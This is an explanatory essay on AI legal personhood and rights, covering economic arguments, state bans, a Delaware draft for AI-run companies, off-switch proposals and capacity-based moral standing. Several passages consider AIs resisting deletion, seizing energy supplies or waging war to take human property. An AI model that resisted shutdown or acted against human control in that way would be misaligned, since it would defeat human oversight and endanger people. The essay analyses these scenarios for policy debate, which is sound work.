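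It is unclear how far this applies to AI. A serf has reason to hold back effort because he gets tired and has a family to feed. An AI has such a reason only if it has goals of its own that its developer has failed to remove. Salib and Goldstein expect this to be the normal case, since nobody knows how to align AIs reliably. If developers learned to do so, most of the argument from effort would no longer apply, although the argument about putting AIs in the right jobs might still hold.

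The proposal would also leave people worse off at first, because AIs would spend part of their earnings on themselves. If AIs consumed half of all resources, as Salib and Goldstein imagine, people would break even once the economy was twice as large as it would have been without AI rights. If, hypothetically, rights raised growth from 3 to 5 per cent a year, that would take 36 years. Salib and Goldstein would tax and redistribute large fortunes, whether humans or AIs held them. They would also let AI companies keep a share of what their AIs earned, so that the companies still had a reason to build them.

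### What people would have left to sell

The peace that Salib and Goldstein describe depends on people having something AIs want to buy. People own land and other resources, but they can sell those only once, so in the long run they need to sell their labor.

People may stay better than AIs at some jobs, such as delicate manual work, for longer than expected, and some customers may prefer a human. Such jobs could account for a growing share of spending as machines make other goods cheaper. But Salib and Goldstein expect AIs to become better at everything eventually, and from that point their argument relies on comparative advantage.

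Supporters of this view give the example of a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant would take an hour and charge $300. Doing the return herself would cost the lawyer $500 in lost fees, so she hires the accountant even though she is faster. An AI can copy itself, so it wouldn't run short of time as she does, but it would run short of something else, perhaps computer chips or energy, which it could save by hiring people.

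Suppose an AI can do a hospital's daily accounts in one hour on a chip, while the bookkeeper from the invented household takes a full day. If the AI could earn $200 in that hour by designing drugs, it would gain by hiring her to do the accounts, as long as her pay for the day plus the value of the chip time spent instructing her and checking her work came to less than $200. The following figures, also invented, show when she could live on the pay.

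| Situation | Value of one chip-hour | Chip time to instruct and check her | Most the AI would pay for her day | Her daily living costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips are scarce | $200 | 15 minutes | $150 | $60 |
| Chips are plentiful | $20 | 15 minutes | $15 | $60 |
| The AI finds her very slow to deal with | $200 | 60 minutes | $0 | $60 |
| Energy and land are scarce too | $200 | 15 minutes | $150 | $400 |

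When only chips are scarce, a human worker gains as the AI becomes more capable. If a chip-hour were worth $2,000, the AI would pay her up to $1,500 a day. This is why Salib and Goldstein think people could become very rich while being worse than AIs at everything. However, competition among millions of job seekers could push her pay well below that maximum, unless AIs had more jobs than there were people to do them.

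When chips are plentiful, an AI saves almost nothing by hiring a human worker. *Liberalism Forever* makes the same point about demand, arguing that human wages fall if AIs run out of valuable things to do. The worker could still find work at $15 a day, but couldn't live on it.

High transaction costs are a worse problem for human workers, because no rise in the value of chips can make up for them. Duvenaud makes this point about the cost of dealing with people, and Goldstein and Salib accept that a very wide gap in intelligence could raise that cost enough to end human employment. They add that such a gap would give both humans and AIs a reason to enhance people's minds, though an AI would pay for that only if it cost less than running more copies of itself.

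When energy is the bottleneck, an AI would bid for the same energy that people need to survive. Salib and Goldstein say that such an AI would want to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They hope that a very capable AI would help build fusion reactors, making energy plentiful and leaving only chips scarce. But an AI that is short of chips has a strong reason to make more, and each new chip needs power and space. Duvenaud expects energy or land to run short, which seems at least as likely as a shortage of chips alone.

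Hanson's argument does not depend on people having jobs. A blogger at Econlib reported after a conversation with Hanson that they both expected wages to fall to subsistence for humans and robots. Humans could still consume far more than those wages would buy. In Hanson's view, their safety depends on what they own, so it is essential that nobody takes it from them.

### Whether AIs could rob humans alone

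*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, argues that even if AIs enforced property rights among themselves, this would probably not protect humans. People have strong property laws but never extended them to dodos, and did not always respect the property of humans from other cultures. Settlers who took land from indigenous people still trusted their own title deeds, so a society can evidently rob outsiders without making its own members fear for their property.

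Hanson would answer that these victims were outsiders. Dodos, for example, were not tied to humans by contracts or loans. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, he recommended making the distinction between humans and AIs less prominent than other distinctions, and using the same or similar institutions to keep peace within and between the two groups. If an AI bank has lent to human homeowners and human pension funds own shares in AI companies, then cancelling human claims would also bankrupt some AIs. The bookkeeper's mortgage would therefore be one of her protections. Hanson also assumed that robots would gain power gradually and obey the law at each step.

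Integration does raise the cost of robbing humans, but it has to last. AIs that planned to take human property could sell their human debts and shares first. They could also write a rule that applied to humans and nobody else, and species is an unusually clear line to draw. A rule against people over 100 might make 90-year-olds nervous, whereas a rule against humans would threaten no AI directly. It would frighten AIs only if they took it as a sign that the majority could break other promises too. That is possible, because AIs may differ from one another in power and design as much as some of them differ from us. It is hard to know without having seen such a society. (The later section on property takes up the historical record of owners who kept or lost their wealth.)

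Salib and Goldstein defend human property mainly by arguing that a war over it would be destructive. They imagine a war that would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and that either side would be equally likely to win. Each side could then expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful split that gave them more. This protects humans less if the AIs are much stronger. If the AIs had a 95 per cent chance of winning and the war would destroy only 2 per cent, they could expect about 93 per cent from fighting, and humans could keep no more than about 7 per cent without giving them a reason to attack. Humans could keep more for as long as there were gains from trade, because a war would destroy those too.

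### People with little property

Secure property does little for a family like the bookkeeper's, which owns too little to live on. Goldstein and Salib expect democracy to help such families. If AI took most people's jobs, most voters would want redistribution, and elected governments tend to respond to such pressure. People would spend the money they received, so companies would still have a reason to make what people wanted. *Liberalism Forever* argues that even if one private company owned all the AI labour, voters could easily expropriate it and share out the proceeds. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that a state funded by AI taxes would keep responding to its voters. A later section covers this dispute.

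The suggestion about expropriation is a problem for the shared-law view. Taking a company's AIs from its owners is different from taking the AIs' own property, but it would still show every AI that a human majority can take what it likes from a rich minority. Salib and Goldstein recognise that extortionate taxes on AIs would destroy the AIs' reasons to cooperate. In the example of the one-sided war, everything humans owned and everything they raised by taxing AIs could together come to no more than 7 per cent of the economy. Humans need not be poor as a result. If the economy had grown twentyfold, 7 per cent of it would be about 1.4 times the whole of today's economy, though the bookkeeper's share would depend on how people divided it.

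As in Mohseni's model, people could ask for more if they could do more damage. Salib and Goldstein suggest building a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs attacked. If this raised the share of all resources destroyed from 2 to 20 per cent, the most that humans could keep would rise from about 7 to 24 per cent. Carrying out the threat would do people fairly little harm, since most of their everyday computing runs on older kinds of chip.

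## The view that only humans should hold rights and control property

Salib and Goldstein would let AIs own property and sue, so that humans and AIs both have something to lose from a war. Supporters of the humans-only view think this would give away the control that keeps people safe. Hoel and Aguirre (2026) make this case at length in *The Rights Monster*. Erik Hoel is a neuroscientist and writer, and Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI. They argue that an AI could not deserve legal personhood as a human being does, and that it should not get personhood for practical reasons, as a company does. Their reasons for the two claims are quite different.

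### Why an AI would not count as a natural person

The argument makes AI personhood depend on consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to be the system, rather than on what the machine is made of. Summarising the paper in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, Hoel (2026) calls it inappropriate to rule out AI personhood merely because of "silicon". Hoel and Aguirre argue that the law recognises human beings as natural persons because each is a rational being who continues to have good and bad experiences over time. An AI would qualify for the same reason only if it had a single, lasting consciousness with real feelings such as pain and joy.

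Some supporters of this view trace the difference between people and companies to medieval Church law. Historians usually credit Pope Innocent IV's commentary of 1250 with the idea of the *persona ficta*, or fictional person, which explained how a monastery could hold rights. Innocent added that a monastery has no soul, so its rights differ in kind from a human being's. The modern argument makes much the same distinction on the basis of consciousness.

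Hoel and Aguirre think the design of current neural networks makes them unlikely to be conscious. They also think that even conscious networks would have the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood, because one model runs as many copies at once. Suppose 10,000 copies of the model behind Luna are at work, and one asks for a right not to be deleted. The right might belong to that copy, to all 10,000, to the stored model or to the character called Luna, and nothing in existing law would settle which.

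Some defenders of AI rights accept much of this. The legal scholar Heather Alexander and the philosopher Jonathan Simon argue that the law could safely give rights to some future AIs, but they agree in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) that today's language models do not qualify, partly because short-lived copies lack the lasting identity a court would need to hold them to a promise. They think a robot might qualify more easily if all its memory and thinking were in its own hardware and nobody could back it up.

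The argument therefore covers AI as it is now, and a different design could escape it. Hoel and Aguirre respond by asking developers to build "qualiaphobic" networks, which would have as little capacity for consciousness as possible. People could then deny AIs rights without wronging anyone. This makes the humans-only rule depend on a rule about engineering, and on some way of checking that developers have obeyed it. As Alexander and Simon point out, researchers have no generally accepted indicators of consciousness. If a developer ignored the rule and built a machine with one lasting stream of experience, Hoel and Aguirre's own test might favour the machine. (The next section covers what people would owe to such a mind, including the "utility monster", whose feelings are so intense that its interests outweigh everyone else's.)

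### Companies with no people in them

A company does not have to be conscious to be a legal person, so an AI could acquire rights through company law without passing any test for consciousness. Over several centuries, companies have gained many of the rights that people have, including, in the United States, the right to spend money on elections. Hoel argues that an AI running a company would inherit all of these rights. It would also be better placed than a company to win more, because people easily come to think of a chatbot as somebody, which hardly anyone does with a company, and because the chatbot can argue for its own rights.

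This slope ends with AIs getting the vote, and they could outnumber people by copying themselves. Hoel doubts that limits like those Goldstein and Salib suggest would last, because an AI with almost any rights could use them to press for others. He thinks giving AIs rights inherently means losing control over them, since the purpose of rights is "freedom from control".

*Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (Ehrett, 2026) gives a legal reason to expect some movement down the slope. American law develops by analogy, so a lawyer could build a respectable argument for AI personhood on the rights that courts have already given to business corporations. But corporate history supports the slippery-slope argument only in part, because corporations still cannot vote or hold office after centuries of gaining rights. Legislatures and courts have granted the entitlements separately, as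 Kurki's picture of personhood as a bundle would suggest. An AI running a company with no staff would be new because it would not need people to speak for it, whereas companies have always relied on people who had to live under whatever laws they won.

A second problem concerns the humans who would stay in charge. Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024), in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, argue that machines are not the kind of thing that can be granted or denied rights. They compare robot rights to corporate rights, which in their view have mainly weakened workers, consumers and voters. Yet the corporations that held those rights had human owners and managers all along. A rule that keeps AI companies under human control would leave power with some humans, but probably not with the bookkeeper's family.

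Hoel and Aguirre propose that every AI system have a natural person in control of it. They would also require a register of AIs, and decisions recorded in a form that people can read in court, so that nobody could use a machine to avoid liability. Human organisations could still use AI. The register and the readable decisions would help a judge assign blame after something goes wrong, but control beforehand is harder to secure. The human review of Luna's dismissal recommendation looks like real control of a single decision. But someone who had to approve 500 recommendations a day would have little choice but to trust the machine, and would be in much the same position as the king in Kulveit's comparison.

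### Shutting AI down and answering for it

Other supporters reach the same conclusion without a theory of consciousness. In March, the Future of Life Institute led *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a statement about keeping humans in charge of AI. According to Alexander and Simon, it calls for a ban on AI personhood. The organisations behind it, which have little else in common, include the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders, Progressive Democrats of America and the campaign group Pause AI.

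Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has called demands for AI rights "a huge mistake". He thinks people must be able to switch off an AI that shows signs of becoming dangerous, and he worries that rights would forbid it. Alexander and Simon list the historian Yuval Harari, the Microsoft AI executive Mustafa Suleyman and the physicist Max Tegmark as sharing this concern.

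Pope Leo XIV gave a different reason when he spoke to a group of AI scientists on October 30, 2026. According to Catholic World News, he said that rights or legal personhood for AI systems risk obscuring human responsibility. He also said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. Proof that an AI was perfectly safe would remove most of Bengio's objection, but it would not answer the Pope's, because people could still blame a safe AI for decisions they were responsible for.

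Companies already try to do this. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal heard a claim from Jake Moffatt, a passenger whom Air Canada's chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and the tribunal rejected the idea. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) treats the case as a direct refusal to separate an AI system from the people behind it. It adds that personhood means little unless the law can impose consequences that matter to the person, and nobody can put an AI in jail. (Salib and Goldstein would fine it instead.)

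American companies have sought free-speech protection for a machine's output without accepting a speaker's responsibility for it. *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Stanger and Schneier, 2026) describes a lawsuit by the mother of a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after months of conversation with a chatbot made by Character.AI. The company argued that the chatbot's words were speech that its users had a constitutional right to receive, and also that it offered a service, which product-liability law does not cover. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway accepted neither argument. When the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI over his suicide, that company also claimed free-speech protection, while pointing out that it offers ChatGPT "as is", with no promise of accuracy. Neither company asked for rights for the machine itself, so a ban on AI personhood would not stop them from trying these arguments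 again.

### What the state bans forbid

By the end of 2026, at least four American states had denied legal personhood to AI by statute.

| State | Year | What the law forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | 2022 | Granting personhood to AI, environmental elements, non-human animals or inanimate objects |
| North Dakota | 2023 | Reading "person" in state law to include AI, environmental elements, animals or inanimate objects |
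| Utah | 2024 | Granting or recognising personhood, by any government body, for AI, land, bodies of water, plants, non-human animals and several other things |
| Tennessee | 2026 | Reading "person" in the state code to include AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware or any type of machine |

The lists in the three earlier laws suggest that legislators were thinking at least as much about campaigns to give rights to rivers and animals. Tennessee's law is only about machines. It became Public Chapter 781 on April 28, 2026, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. In the Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), the sponsors, Michele Reneau and Mark Pody, justified it by pointing to chatbots on ballots, deaths linked to AI companions, and companies that had appointed AI-powered robots as chief executives.

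A definition of "person" addresses only part of this. It should prevent a chatbot from running for office or holding any post that the law reserves for a person, but it doesn't regulate companion chatbots or stop human directors from following an AI's advice on everything. Tennessee's definition still covers corporations and other organisations, according to another tracker, LegiPlex. Andon Market could therefore move to Nashville without breaking the new law, because Luna doesn't own or sign anything in its own right.

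Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would deny AI systems legal personhood and also bar them from owning property or serving as a company's officer, director or manager. This comes closer to what Hoel and Aguirre want, but it too would let a human director sign whatever an AI had drafted.

State bans also have limited reach, because American states ordinarily recognise companies formed under one another's laws. If another state let an AI manage a company, that company might do business in Tennessee as a "person" even though the AI running it was not one there. Nobody has tested this in court, and Tennessee could pass a law to exclude such companies.

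### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

Delaware, where a large share of American companies are registered, may test this view. *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a state House of Representatives draft dated June 2, would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC. The bill would need a three-fifths vote in each house to pass.

An AI agent would manage the AIC and run its business. Each AIC would have exactly one owner, called its member. During the trial period that owner would have to be another Delaware entity, such as a corporation or a limited liability company (LLC), and one AIC could not own another. In most of the draft, "person" has its usual legal meaning, but where the word refers to the manager it means an AI agent, a reading that Tennessee's statute rules out.

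The AI agent would own nothing. The AIC would be legally separate from its owner, so the company would hold the cash, the stock and any buildings. The owner would have a right to the profits and to whatever was left after the company had closed and paid its creditors. The owner would also choose the agent, could change its training and could close the company at any time. Only the owner could sue in the company's name. If the owner disappeared, the company would have to close, so it could not be left without an owner.

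Hoel is therefore wrong, at least under this draft, to say that the AI would inherit all of the company's rights. The agent could use the company's powers for as long as the owner allowed it. But it could trade, spend money and even decide to pay out profits without human approval. The owner must name a human representative, but that person need not supervise the agent. The draft also places no condition on who owns the owner. An AIC could perhaps buy an ordinary LLC, which could then own a second AIC, and the human at the top of such a chain might know very little about what went on at the bottom.

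#### The trial and its limits

The draft sets up a "regulatory sandbox", a trial in which the state relaxes some rules for approved businesses and watches what happens. The sandbox would last 30 months, each test could run for up to 24 months, and the act would expire 36 months after passage unless legislators extended it. A committee with ten voting members, including the state's attorney general and chief justice, would approve applicants. It could excuse them from particular state rules if the agency in charge of those rules agreed, but not from criminal law, consumer protection law or claims for damages.

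Under the draft, an AIC could test its business only with a "counterparty", which must be an entity and so cannot be an individual. Luna, for example, could not run Andon Market as an AIC and sell a candle to someone who walked in. The trial would cover machine-run companies dealing with other organisations, which is close to the economy that Petersson described.

Applicants would have to swear that they could terminate their AI agent at the end of the trial, or sooner if the state suspended them. If the official in charge had reasonable grounds to believe that a business was breaking the law or harming the state's residents, the official could suspend it at once and order its AIC to dissolve. These shut-down powers are stronger than those the state has over an ordinary company that relies on AI.

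Regulators, auditors and grand juries could see the records that businesses gave the committee, but the public could not. The committee would have to publish a final report within six months of the last test, but outsiders would have little to check it against. Nobody could appeal to a court against the committee's decision to admit or refuse an applicant.

#### Who would pay for harm

Under the liability rules in the Delaware House of Representatives' draft, an AI-run company (AIC) is presumed to know whatever its agent knows or could work out. The agent is presumed to have intended its actions and any consequences that a sensible human would have foreseen, so an AIC would have difficulty defending itself by arguing that nobody meant any harm.

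Each AIC would also have to be "adequately capitalized". It would need cash, or investments it could quickly turn into cash, at least equal to a minimum that Delaware's secretary of state would set. Its assets would have to exceed its debts by more than that minimum, and it would need enough capital for its kind of business. In return, a court could not hold the owner liable merely because the AIC had acted as the owner's agent. The owner would lose this protection by using the AIC to commit fraud or willfully break the law, or by knowingly letting it operate outside its stated purpose.

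Suppose, with invented figures, that the minimum is $100,000 and an AIC operates a delivery van. It has assets of $350,000, including enough cash, and debts of $200,000, so it meets the numerical tests. The van then injures a pedestrian, who wins $2 million. The company now owes $2.2 million and still has only $350,000 in assets. If all its creditors rank equally, the pedestrian gets about $318,000, or 16 per cent of the award.

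It is unclear whether the owner must cover the rest. One clause requires the owner to keep adding money so that the AIC stays adequately capitalised, and lets creditors enforce that duty. Read literally, it would require the owner to pay in about $1.95 million more. Another clause frees the owner from the company's debts, "by way of contribution or otherwise". A court could not fully apply both clauses, and its choice between them would determine whether the AIC had limited liability.

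If the owner is protected, it has a reason to split up its business. A firm that ran ten such vans as a single AIC would have assets of $3.5 million and debts of $2 million, and the injured pedestrian would recover $1.75 million. If each van had its own AIC, the pedestrian would get $318,000 as before, because the other nine companies would owe nothing. The draft does not limit how many AICs one owner may form. The committee could refuse an owner who tried this, or decide that each company had too little capital for its line of business, but both safeguards depend on officials noticing the pattern.

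Owners were splitting businesses into many companies to limit their liability long before AI agents existed. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), New York's highest court considered a taxi operator who had divided his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. It held that this alone did not make him personally liable to a man hit by one of the cabs. The work of running so many companies properly, with separate accounts, contracts and decisions, has limited the practice. AI managers would do that work at very low cost.

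#### The case for trying it

The draft's stated purpose is to give businesses limited access to the market to test new uses of AI agents. The committee would also recommend changes to the state's law. There is a reasonable case that the draft would improve on current practice. An ordinary Delaware LLC needs no minimum capital and no proof that anybody can switch off its software, and its human manager may do whatever an AI suggests. An AIC would at least have to register, keep some cash and tell its trading partners that they were dealing with an AIC.

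Argentina's president, Javier Milei, made a bolder proposal, for "non-human corporations", in the *Financial Times* in June 2026. In reply, the Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs be people too* called AI personhood "a profoundly bad idea" and noted Milei's own statement that letting AIs use independent judgement "entails real risks". Hoel and Aguirre object to the Delaware plan in particular because it would give an AI agent corporate rights in practice. The plan's text supports their objection on day-to-day power but not on ownership, since it hands management to the agent but leaves the property with the owner. It therefore meets only half of the humans-only view, which holds that humans should both own property and manage it.

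### Whether rights would rule out an off-switch

Bengio's objection rests on the assumption that an AI with rights would be harder to stop. Alexander and Simon dispute this by asking how American law would treat a future AI that counted as a natural person. They do not urge anyone to build such an AI, and they write that banning the development of such systems may be plan A and that theirs is plan B.

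Alexander and Simon set aside AIs that act only through companies, as in Delaware, because a state can dissolve any company it has created. Dissolving the company would end its power to trade but would not by itself stop the software, so Delaware's requirement about terminating the agent matters. A natural person is a harder case because no government may dissolve one. They suppose that an AI person would have a fundamental right to continue existing, comparable to a human's right to life.

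Their argument depends on the difference between an off-switch and a kill-switch. An off-switch suspends the AI and saves its weights (the numbers that hold what a model has learned) and current state, so that it can later resume where it stopped. A kill-switch destroys it. Suspension would restrict the AI's liberty without ending its existence. Governments already restrict human liberty for public safety when they quarantine the sick, commit people to psychiatric hospitals or hold suspects before trial. A suspended AI would experience nothing, unlike a prisoner, who lives through the sentence and grows older. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company lasts, which suggests that storage is affordable.

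Courts that balance one right against another usually require the least restrictive measure that achieves the goal. Deleting an AI because it might become dangerous could fail that test, while suspending it would normally pass. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the leading American case on fair procedure, courts also weigh the risk of error. Suppose a million AI persons exist and a monitoring system wrongly flags one in a thousand as dangerous each year. Deleting those flagged would destroy 1,000 harmless persons annually, while suspending them would only delay them.

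Alexander and Simon sketch a procedure modelled on quarantine. A trusted AI that was not a person would watch for signs of danger and suspend any AI person that showed them. They suggest using Scientist AI, a system that Bengio's own nonprofit, LawZero, has proposed. AI persons would also promise to report dangerous tendencies in themselves. After a suspension, a board of humans and AI persons would hear the case, and an agent chosen in advance would speak for the suspended AI. The board could restore the AI or keep it inactive, subject to regular reviews at which the government might have to justify continuing the suspension. An AI that had already done serious harm would face a trial and possibly deletion, under the same standards as a death penalty.

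They also think rights could make an AI easier to switch off, because it would have less reason to resist. For example, an AI might count deletion as a loss of 100, temporary suspension as a loss of 2 and fighting back as a loss of 10. If fighting back would work, the AI should resist deletion and accept suspension. However, the AI has to believe the guarantee that suspension is temporary. If it expected the review board never to release it, it would see little difference between suspension and deletion.

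This answers the narrow legal form of Bengio's worry, because a right to exist need not include a right to keep running, and existing law has ways to separate the two. The proposal does less about the AIs that worry him most, since the off-switch would work best on the AIs that least need one. Alexander and Simon would reserve personhood for AIs that can follow moral principles and keep promises. They accept that an AI that couldn't learn to do so would probably get no rights and would presumably resist being switched off.

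There would also be drawbacks for people. Storing a dangerous AI is riskier than deleting it, because somebody could steal or restart it, and Alexander and Simon concede that a small risk would remain. The government would have to pay for storage, hearings and perhaps research into retraining the AIs it had suspended. Alexander and Simon also raise, without endorsing, the possibility that a right to exist could include a claim to the energy an AI needs to run. Such a claim would compete directly with the bookkeeper's need for heating. Humans would sit on the review board alongside AI persons, so they would no longer decide alone which machines to stop. However, Alexander and Simon suggest that courts might treat humans as a vulnerable class with a right to extra protection.

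### Whether permanent bans are premature

The state bans apply to every AI, whatever its characteristics. Alexander and Simon would instead have legislators set criteria for personhood with help from scientists, then ask whether a given system meets them. They fear conflict if an AI meets the usual criteria but the law still classes it as an object. In her study of states that refused to recognise nomadic peoples as persons before the law, Alexander found that serious harm and sometimes armed conflict followed. Everyone could have recognised those peoples as human beings, so the comparison helps only if the AI does meet the criteria for personhood.

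Supporters of the bans can reply that Idaho could repeal its law in any session, whereas taking rights back from AIs that already held property and had lawyers would be much harder. This difference is a good reason to refuse rights while the facts are unclear. It is a weaker reason to refuse to set criteria for granting them, since legislators who wait until a plausible candidate exists may have to write the rules in a hurry while that candidate and its owner lobby them.

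In *Robot Rights without Human Frights*, the legal theorist Raffael Fasel takes seriously the fear that robot rights would threaten human status, but does not accept a ban on them. Fasel argues that the main threat comes from basing an AI's rights on its individual characteristics. If rights depended on intelligence, for example, a person with dementia might seem to deserve fewer than a clever robot. Fasel thinks the law could avoid this by giving robots rights on some other basis.

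## The view that standing depends on capacities and not on species

The capacity view, which grew out of a debate about animals, bases moral standing on a being's individual characteristics, above all on whether it can feel. Fasel, by contrast, would keep a robot's rights separate from its individual characteristics.

### Singer's argument about animals

The philosopher Peter Singer (1986) thinks the basic principle of equality extends to animals, and that there is nothing absurd about this. To make the point, he retells in *All Animals Are Equal* how the Cambridge philosopher Thomas Taylor answered Mary Wollstonecraft's 1792 defence of women's rights with an anonymous parody. Taylor tried to make her arguments look absurd by suggesting that if they worked for women, they should work for dogs, cats and horses too.

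Singer argues that human equality is a rule about how to treat people, under which similar interests get equal weight. People differ in intelligence, strength and kindness, but the rule still applies. He asks how greater intelligence can entitle humans to use animals if it does not entitle one person to use another. Giving animals' interests equal weight could still mean treating them differently from humans, since a pig has no use for a vote.

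Singer argues that a being must be able to suffer or enjoy something to have interests, so a mouse has interests but a stone does not. He therefore draws the line for moral standing at sentience, and thinks drawing it at intelligence would be as arbitrary as drawing it at skin colour. An adult ape is more aware of what is happening to it than a newborn baby is, so he argues that scientists who would experiment on the ape but never on an orphaned baby must be relying on species alone. He calls this speciesism and compares it to racism.

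Under this argument, the bookkeeper would keep her standing after a machine took her job, and the machine's greater intelligence would not give it the right to use her. The capacity view threatens her position only if other beings turn out to have claims like hers.

### From animals to machines

Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, applied the same reasoning to computers. Under their principle of substrate non-discrimination, two beings have the same moral status if they function alike, have the same conscious experience and differ only in their material. They argue that rejecting this principle would be like accepting racism. Bostrom had stated the idea earlier in *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds* (2001), where he called the opposite view "carbon-chauvinism". The 2011 paper adds a matching principle about origins, under which a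 designed mind has the same status as an identical mind that arose naturally, just as a cloned baby would have the same status as any other.

These principles do not imply that a computer could be conscious, and they allow a being's material to matter if it affects what the being can feel. They also apply only to minds that are alike in every other way, and a language model differs from a person in many ways. Hoel, too, thinks silicon is not a barrier in itself, so he and supporters of the capacity view disagree mainly about which machines could feel and whether anyone should build them.

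Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. If a being can suffer or enjoy its life, its interests count in their own right.
2. Similar interests deserve equal weight, whatever the species, material or origin of the beings that have them.
3. Some AI systems could suffer or enjoy their lives.
4. Those AI systems would therefore have moral standing, and their interests would deserve the same weight as similar human interests.

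In 2023, the philosophers Jeff Sebo, of New York University, and Robert Long argued that people owe some consideration to any being with a non-negligible chance of being conscious. They suggested that one chance in a thousand is enough, and that some AI systems would pass that mark by 2030. Their approach is meant to avoid having to settle which AI systems, if any, can suffer.

People reason like this about other risks, and few would demolish a building that had a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a child. But the argument leaves open how much consideration is due. Suppose a million copies of a model each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being conscious. Multiplying that chance by the number of copies would give them as much weight as 1,000 beings known to be conscious. But the copies share a design, so probably either all of them are conscious or none is. In that case, the odds are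 999 to 1 that people would be making sacrifices for copies that aren't conscious.

### Minds that gain more from the same resources

Even if the interests of machines and people counted equally, people might not get an equal share of resources. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick objected to utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total wellbeing, by imagining a "utility monster" that gains more from any sacrifice than everyone else loses. Utilitarians would apparently have to sacrifice everyone to it. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that engineers might one day build such beings. They prefer the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that derives wellbeing from resources with superhuman efficiency.

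The simplest route is through lower resource needs, since a digital mind needs no house, food or medicine. In one of their illustrations, the energy that keeps a human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which gives 120 months of life instead of one. This route requires only that a digital mind's life be about as good as a person's.

Other routes depend on what wellbeing is. If it consists of pleasure, a designer could improve on what evolution gave humans. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chance of having more offspring, whereas no single meal improves that chance nearly as much, so natural selection may have made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures. A designer could make pleasure as strong as the worst pains and remove the boredom that dulls it. If wellbeing consists of getting what one wants, a designer could build a mind whose only wish is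 that at least fourteen stars exist. Many philosophers would deny that satisfying such a wish adds to wellbeing, but virtual worlds could also satisfy ordinary desires for friendship, knowledge and achievement using few resources.

Digital minds could also think faster than human brains. To a mind running a thousand times faster, one second would feel like about 17 minutes. Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask whether its pain would be more urgent than a person's, because it would suffer for longer while waiting for help. But if running twice as fast takes twice as many chips, a faster mind experiences more in the same time, but no more in total than two minds running at half its speed would on the same chips.

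Most of this is speculation about minds that nobody has built. Shulman and Bostrom reply that there are nine routes to super-beneficiaries, and only one has to work. Having nine routes makes super-beneficiaries more likely, but all nine assume that digital minds can have wellbeing, so the case is less secure than it would be if the routes were independent.

### Copies and the basic income

Their list also includes copying. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a forum post, objects that they seem to conflate one mind that outweighs a human with many minds that together outweigh a human. The objection is fair, and the difference matters for policy. A limit on copying could keep many ordinary digital minds from collectively outweighing human claims, but it would not address a single mind that gained a million times as much as a person from the same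 money.

The number of digital minds could still be a serious problem. Suppose a town of 1,000 people spends $2 million a month on a universal basic income, which gives each person $2,000. If 1,000 digital minds with an equal claim move in, everyone gets $1,000. If the digital minds then double in number five times, there are 33,000 claimants and each gets about $61. A digital mind might live well on that, but a human could not. Bostrom and Yudkowsky think the doublings could take minutes or hours if there were enough hardware.

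The town could instead give the money to whoever would benefit most from it, but then nearly all of it would go to the digital minds, because they are cheap to support. People who reject utilitarianism face this problem too. Someone who believes in strong property rights can say that nobody may take the bookkeeper's house to help a digital mind, but that belief doesn't protect her basic income, which depends on how the state ranks competing needs.

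Shulman and Bostrom argue that the law could restrict copying and voting by digital minds without ranking humans above machines. If people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor, governments would surely limit the practice or make parents set aside enough money in advance to support each child. If people could clone themselves before an election, the law might make them share one vote with their clones. A rule that would be fair to humans with those powers is also fair to digital minds that have them. This argument is strong because it protects the UBI and accepts every premise of the capacity view. But the rules have to be in place before the copies are made, because copies that already exist have the same claims as anyone else.

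### A small share for humans

Shulman and Bostrom also compare three ways of dividing the world's resources between humans and super-beneficiaries. The judgements in the table are theirs.

| Share for humans | Share for super-beneficiaries | For a utilitarian who wants the most wellbeing | From an ordinary human point of view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | Far below the best | The best |
| 0% | 100% | The best | A disaster |
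| 0.01% | 99.99% | About 99.99% as good as the best | Perhaps more than 90% as good as the best |

The human figure in the last row assumes astronomical wealth. On that assumption, the division seems very good for both sides, and it should also appeal to people who are unsure which moral theory is right, since it comes close to the best outcome on either. At today's level of world output, however, 0.01 per cent would be less than two dollars a year for each person. The economy would have to grow 10,000-fold before that share equalled everything the world produces now, which would take about 312 years at 3 per cent annual growth and about 35 years at 30 per cent.

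Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that the bargain would also be hard to keep, because either side might later override the other's interests. A strict utilitarian who agreed to the split beforehand would still want the super-beneficiaries to have the last 0.01 per cent once they existed. Shulman and Bostrom suggest, among other measures, creating a large majority of digital minds that want to preserve the arrangement. They compare the human share to the support that societies already give to the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family.

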